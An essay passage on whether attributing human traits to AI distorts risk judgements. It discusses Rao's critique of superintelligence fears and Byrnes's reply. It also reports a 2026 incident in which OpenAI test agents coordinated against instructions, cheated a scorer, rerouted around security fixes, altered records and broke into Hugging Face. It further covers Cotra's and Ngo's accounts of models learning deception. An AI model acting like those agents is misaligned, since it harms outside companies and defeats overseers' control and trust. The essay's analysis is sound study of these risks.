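Ullrich and colleagues describe a survey in which Adam Waytz and colleagues asked people how far they would trust a person or a machine with tasks such as predicting heart attacks and detecting lies. Participants who were more inclined to attribute human qualities to non-human things also trusted machines more with important decisions. This tendency may have affected their judgement, but whether it made their judgement worse depends on how well the machine performs. If a program predicts heart attacks better than doctors do, the people who trusted it more judged it more accurately, even if their reason was bad.

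To find out whether human-likeness makes judgements worse, researchers would have to compare people's expectations of a machine with what it can do. They could install the same software in two robots that were identical except that one had a human face, and ask people to predict which of 50 unfamiliar tasks each robot would complete. If people made more mistakes about the robot with the face, its appearance would have distorted their judgement. The researchers could also ask the participants whether any robot with a human face must be generally intelligent. If those who said yes made most of the extra mistakes, that would be good evidence that human-likeness distorts judgement. The studies described here measure people's impressions but don't compare them with what the machines can do.

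Human comparisons can also be the best available starting point, since people are the only agreed example of broad intelligence. A tester who wants to know whether a machine can plan will probably begin with plans that people make. Phillips and de Visser imagine a robot that moves away whenever someone approaches. One observer might think it is frightened and another that it is politely giving way. Both interpret the robot as they would a person, and both can correctly predict that it will move away next time.

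The two models predict different behaviour in other situations. A frightened robot would presumably keep its distance even if someone needed help, while a polite one might come closer. An observer can test these predictions and drop the model that fails. Dietrich and colleagues add that people often assume a machine perceives the same surroundings as they do, when it may detect much less or something different. Anyone trying to explain why the robot moves away should therefore also find out what its sensors can detect, since it may not be able to tell a person from a door.

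## What the dispute changes in arguments about AI risk

People who worry about AI risk mostly worry about what a machine might do, and a machine that could disable a power grid would be dangerous with or without a face. They may therefore not need a view on whether human-like traits guarantee general intelligence. One critic argues, however, that their worries do depend on human-likeness, because these people start from their own minds and imagine something larger.

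### Rao's argument

The technology writer Venkatesh Rao, in *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, accepts that AI can cause ordinary accidents, such as a misread X-ray or a faulty update that disables a fleet of cars. He rejects the fear that AI is dangerous in a way that bridges and chemicals are not. He thinks this fear comes from attributing to machines "super" versions of traits people see in themselves, such as consciousness, intention and general intelligence. In his view, these traits are so poorly defined that preparing for a superintelligent machine is like arming a ship against the dragons on an old map, when any real dangers would be storms and sharks.

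His argument depends on a phrase from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who asked what it is like to be a bat. If an animal has experiences, there is something it is like to be that animal, whereas there is nothing it is like to be a brick. Nagel was asking what being a bat is like for the bat. A person could get a faint idea of a bat's life by wearing a helmet that turned sonar into pressure on the scalp, but that wouldn't answer his question.

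Rao sets two conditions that a machine must meet before a special fear of it makes sense. There must be something it is like to be the machine, and its experience must connect it with reality more richly than ours does in at least one respect. He complains that nearly everyone argues about how far machines will surpass us and skips the question of whether they experience anything. His argument runs roughly as follows:

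1. Words such as "consciousness" and "general intelligence" are vague attempts to describe what it is like to be a creature like us.
2. So the claim that a machine has more of these traits than we do makes sense only if there is something it is like to be that machine.
3. Nobody has shown this of existing AI systems or of the future ones that people extrapolate from them.
4. So the superintelligence that people fear is not yet a coherent idea.

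Rao says people pick something they can count, such as how many moves ahead a Go program looks, and extend the trend instead of showing that the machine has experiences. They treat the bigger number as greater intelligence, though he points out that by this measure a printed bus timetable is smarter than anyone who can't memorise it. They then assume that intentions and self-awareness have grown with the number, and end up imagining a being with a will of its own.

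The timetable joke works against measuring intelligence by counting moves, but not against defining it as success across many environments, because a timetable can't respond when roadworks close a street. Such definitions also cast doubt on the first step of the argument. Under Legg and Hutter's, for example, someone can claim that one machine is more intelligent than another without any view about what it is like to be either. Rao asks for evidence that "general" intelligence is a coherent extension of the simple kind that lets a chip do arithmetic. Disagreements about how to measure general intelligence give him some support, but a term can be meaningful even when people dispute its boundaries.

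### The robot salamander

Rao doubts that computation can produce experience, but he explores the possibility with a thought experiment. Someone replaces the neurons in a living salamander's brain with silicon circuits that do the same jobs, as Chalmers imagined for a person, until the whole brain is silicon. Someone also builds a second robot salamander from scratch, with the same kind of brain. The two behave alike. Perhaps both have experiences, or neither does, or only the one that began as a living animal does.

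Rao finds none of these answers obviously true. He can't think of a good reason why experience must appear or disappear during the replacement, or why it can't. He therefore stays open to the possibility that there is something it is like to be a computer.

He chose a salamander because salamanders are not clever. Salamanders, like Seth's bats, suggest that experience alone does not bring general intelligence. But Rao has to rule out the possibility that a machine could be generally intelligent without any experience, and neither example does that.

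### Location, bodies and internet text

Rao thinks experience develops when a creature has an orderly world to experience. A baby gradually learns to tell itself apart from its surroundings, and later learns that other people have minds. It can do this because its surroundings have structure. It can handle nearby things, and more distant ones shift predictably as it moves. Rao thinks text and pictures collected from the internet lack this structure, so a program trained on them has at best something like a dream. His examples are OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and its image generator DALL-E 2.

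Rao thinks a robot has a better chance. It occupies a particular place, has a boundary between itself and everything else, and is made of matter that it may try to protect. He calls location and embodiment only "partially sufficient" for there to be something it is like to be the robot, so he isn't claiming that every robot has experiences, let alone general intelligence. He says that anyone who wanted to build a dangerous "super" AI should start with this kind of structured experience, but he thinks success is about as likely as discovering that ghosts are real.

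He gives little argument for that estimate, and one of his examples raises a problem for his view of language models. He allows that there may be something it is like to be AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero has no physical body and interacts only with a Go board. If orderly feedback from a game can produce a trace of experience, recent language models might have one too, because developers let them act on computers and reward them for succeeding. Rao's objection to GPT-3, that it learned only from a heap of text, applies less well to them.

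### Byrnes's reply

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, is willing to suppose that a powerful AI would need a robot body, but in a comment that another reader posted under Rao's essay, he asks why this should reassure anyone. Rao might think nobody will ever build such an AI, that it would not want to crush humanity, or that it would not be able to. Byrnes disagrees with all three. He says that "never" is a very long time and that nobody has solved the alignment problem of making an AI's goals match what people want.

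To show that such an AI could be powerful enough, Byrnes imagines a program that runs essentially the same algorithms as the brain of John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped found game theory and modern computing. The program runs a hundred times faster than his brain did and can copy itself instantly. Eventually there could be billions of such AIs with different skills and experiences.

At that speed, one copy would do a year's thinking in less than four days. A thousand copies would do 100,000 years' thinking in one calendar year, though they would still have to wait for experiments to finish and concrete to set. Each copy would be very human-like, since it would reason as a particular person did and have no better ideas than he had. The copies would be dangerous because of their speed and number, which are not human-like. Byrnes adds that needing a body would not prevent copying,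 because a mind trained in a robot could be given a simulated body.

The example assumes that a computer can reproduce what a brain does, which some of Rao's readers will doubt. But Byrnes's main point doesn't depend on that assumption. If a machine needs a body to become capable, people who want capable machines have a reason to give them bodies, and many companies already build robots. Rao's argument would then change how people expect dangerous AI to arrive, but not show that the danger is imaginary.

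### Whether effective action requires experience

In a longer reply to Rao, a critic questions whether arguments about risk need the idea of experience at all. The critic imagines a language model that has its owner's credit card and learns of a worker's death. The model might find the family's address and send flowers, fail to find the right website, or commission a mausoleum based on the ancient one at Halicarnassus. Each outcome would matter to the card's owner, and one can describe them all without saying what it is like to be the model.

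The critic draws on two arguments from 2022. Ajeya Cotra described a company that trains one model on many tasks, from writing software to forecasting, and rewards it when people approve of the results. She argued that this would encourage the model to plan far ahead and understand its trainers' psychology. It could then learn to appear helpful while pursuing something else. Richard Ngo described a similar path in which a neural network first learns to represent outcomes that tend to earn rewards, then learns about its own situation, and finally pursues large-scale goals that its trainers would not have approved.

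Both arguments were speculative, and in 2022 the evidence for them was mostly small failures in artificial settings. But neither relies on the sufficiency claim, because both assume only that training can produce certain abilities.

Rao thinks engineers can handle AI risks as they handle other risks. The critic replies that AI systems could fail together and deceive people, whereas bridges mostly fail one at a time. Trading algorithms are a closer comparison, because the firms that use them are opaque and closely connected, so one failure can cause others. Engineers also usually learn from failures, but that would not help if people could not recover from the first serious AI failure.

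The two sides therefore disagree about whether a machine needs experience, or a sense of self like ours, to act effectively. Rao may mean that a machine without a coherent world of its own would keep having problems in the real one. This is plausible, but to avoid those problems a machine needs accurate information about its surroundings, what it can control and what others are likely to do. A delivery robot can store the difference between its own wheels and the kerb without, as far as anyone knows, feeling anything. It is less clear whether a machine could store and use much richer information of this kind without experience. As Seth noted, the answer may depend on whether the question is about what is logically possible or what real systems can do.

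Something can be harmful without experiencing anything. Evolution has no feelings or plans, yet it keeps producing viruses that kill people and disrupt economies. But a system that changes its methods to reach a goal is a better test of whether effective action requires experience, because a virus cannot think of another approach when its first one fails.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit flaws in software. Each task required an agent (a model that carries out a series of actions on a computer) to retrieve a hidden piece of data. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. But many communicated with each other, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

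*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning, mostly from 7 to 13 July.

On 8 July, an agent started a message board after concluding that it could not solve its task legitimately. More than 50 agents posted on it within a few hours. They soon discovered how to work out the hidden data for any task, but they mistakenly thought the automatic scorer would reject answers they had clearly cheated to get. About 1,200 agents used the board to help one another cheat, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, most often to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it.

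OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company's scorer did not check how agents had found the data, so the attack did not improve their scores. It also reports that OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks before the incident. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

The agents divided up the work, with some looking for weaknesses, some looking for passwords and other credentials, and some coordinating the rest. A few ended their own attempts so that others could learn how the scorer responded. One agent noted that it should not harm outside systems and paused, but another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that agents often recognised that hacking real companies had nothing to do with their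 assignment, but that most carried on. The group was not always well coordinated. One agent complained that others were blocking its work and had ignored its requests to pause.

When this report says an agent "thought" or "recognised" something, it means what the agent wrote in its reasoning and how it then behaved. The agents worked effectively towards a goal for days, changed their methods when they met obstacles and obtained private data from a company that had nothing to do with the test. They did this without robot bodies, so AI systems do not need bodies to cause this kind of harm.

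The case also challenges the idea that effective action requires experience. If that idea is right, these agents had experiences, and anyone who finds that hard to believe has a reason to reject it. Rao could reply that nothing the agents did was "super" in his sense, since human hackers also break into companies. But then a machine need not meet his two conditions to do serious harm.

The case also supports Byrnes's point about copying. Greenblatt attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol and says the main model involved was an internal research model, so most of the agents were probably copies of a single model. OpenAI says the agents could do far more by pooling their work than any one of them might have done alone.

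The attack is much weaker evidence that the agents were generally intelligent. OpenAI was testing the models' computer security skills and had reduced their usual safeguards for the test. The agents also put a lot of effort into tricking a scorer they had misunderstood.

Some people see the incident as an ordinary security failure. In a later newsletter, Rao contrasts this interpretation with the idea that the agents had begun an autonomous machine civilisation. OpenAI's account gives some support to the security-failure interpretation. A team there had noticed an agent using a message board in late May, but the leaders who responded to a security problem in early July did not know how significant this was.

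Even so, unlike a bridge, the agents found a way around repairs. In early July, OpenAI's security staff blocked one route that agents had used and rebuilt the affected service, which erased an earlier message board. By 8 July, agents had found a way to create another message board. Engineers may still be able to control this kind of risk, but they have to expect the system to look for a way around each repair.

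### What the agents' messages show about experience

Much of the public argument was about whether the agents were conscious. The agents called themselves a "collective" and a "swarm" and discussed whether to "sacrifice" themselves, and one was asked to accept "permadeath". Semafor's *OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack reveals questions about AI predictability* (2026) points out that AI models work by mathematics but communicate in English, which made the message board look like a group of people talking. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the agents a "civilization" and gave some of them nicknames from ancient history.

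Gizmodo's reporter, who also used words such as "altruism" for the agents' behaviour, warns against mistaking human-like language for conscious experience. The warning is sound, because models trained on human writing would probably talk about sacrifice whether or not they felt anything. For the same reason, the messages cannot show that the agents felt nothing. An agent that ended its attempt gave up its chance of completing its task, but we cannot tell from the records whether it experienced anything in doing so.

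OpenAI identified four patterns behind the agents' behaviour: reward hacking (getting a reward in a way that developers did not intend), persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication and a tendency to adopt other agents' goals. The Korea Times' *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (2026) contrasts this explanation with one based on emotion or mortality. OpenAI's explanation is a good one, and it accounts for what happened without referring to feelings, but it doesn't rule them out. A dog may fetch a ball because its owner has rewarded it for fetching, but that does not mean the dog feels nothing.

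Platformer reports the argument that AI agents are nothing to worry about because they have no agency. This argument treats agency, a human-like trait, as necessary for doing harm. But the agents intruded on Hugging Face's servers, even if it is wrong to say that they had intentions.

Ann Dooms, a professor at VUB in Brussels, has a better objection to treating the agents as people. She argues that it shields serious technical mistakes from scrutiny and even leads people to admire OpenAI. If people discuss the agents as a new society, they may forget to ask why the barriers around them were so weak. Her objection is close to the distortion claim, but it does not depend on anyone believing the sufficiency claim.

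### When thinking of machines as people helps

*Anthropomorphizing AI might be good, actually* defends comparing AI to people as a way to understand its dangers. People are aware of their situation, pursue goals persistently, solve unfamiliar problems and sometimes deceive one another. They also seek money and power, which are useful for almost any goal. Dangerous AI might have all these properties, and people have a lot of practice predicting creatures that have them. The author believes only weakly that the comparison's advantages outweigh its disadvantages.

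The Hugging Face case gives this view some support. Suppose a company locked 1,200 skilled people in separate rooms, gave many of them impossible exams and rewarded them only for right answers. A sensible manager would expect some of them to look for ways to cheat and to pass notes if they could. Someone who thought of the agents as search engines or calculators would have been less likely to foresee this. We can use the comparison to predict behaviour without assuming that the agents felt frustrated.

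But the comparison would also have led to mistakes. People who cheat in an exam usually try to hide it from other people. Greenblatt reports that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, though some tried to alter the records of their own actions. They were mostly trying to fool an automatic scorer. An investigator who looked only for attempts to deceive staff could have missed much of what they were doing.

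The essay's author also hopes that human-like agents will alarm the public before AI becomes powerful enough to take over. A commenter suggests the opposite could happen, because some people have fallen in love with chatbots and may not want to hear that chatbots are dangerous. Both reactions seem likely, and neither depends on how dangerous a particular system is.

According to the same essay, the most serious risk of the comparison is that people will expect machines to share the instincts that make most humans fairly safe to live with. An employer can usually trust a bookkeeper with the company's money because most people feel guilty about stealing and care what their colleagues think of them. An AI agent might write as politely as the bookkeeper and understand the rules just as well, but lack whatever makes her follow them when nobody is watching.
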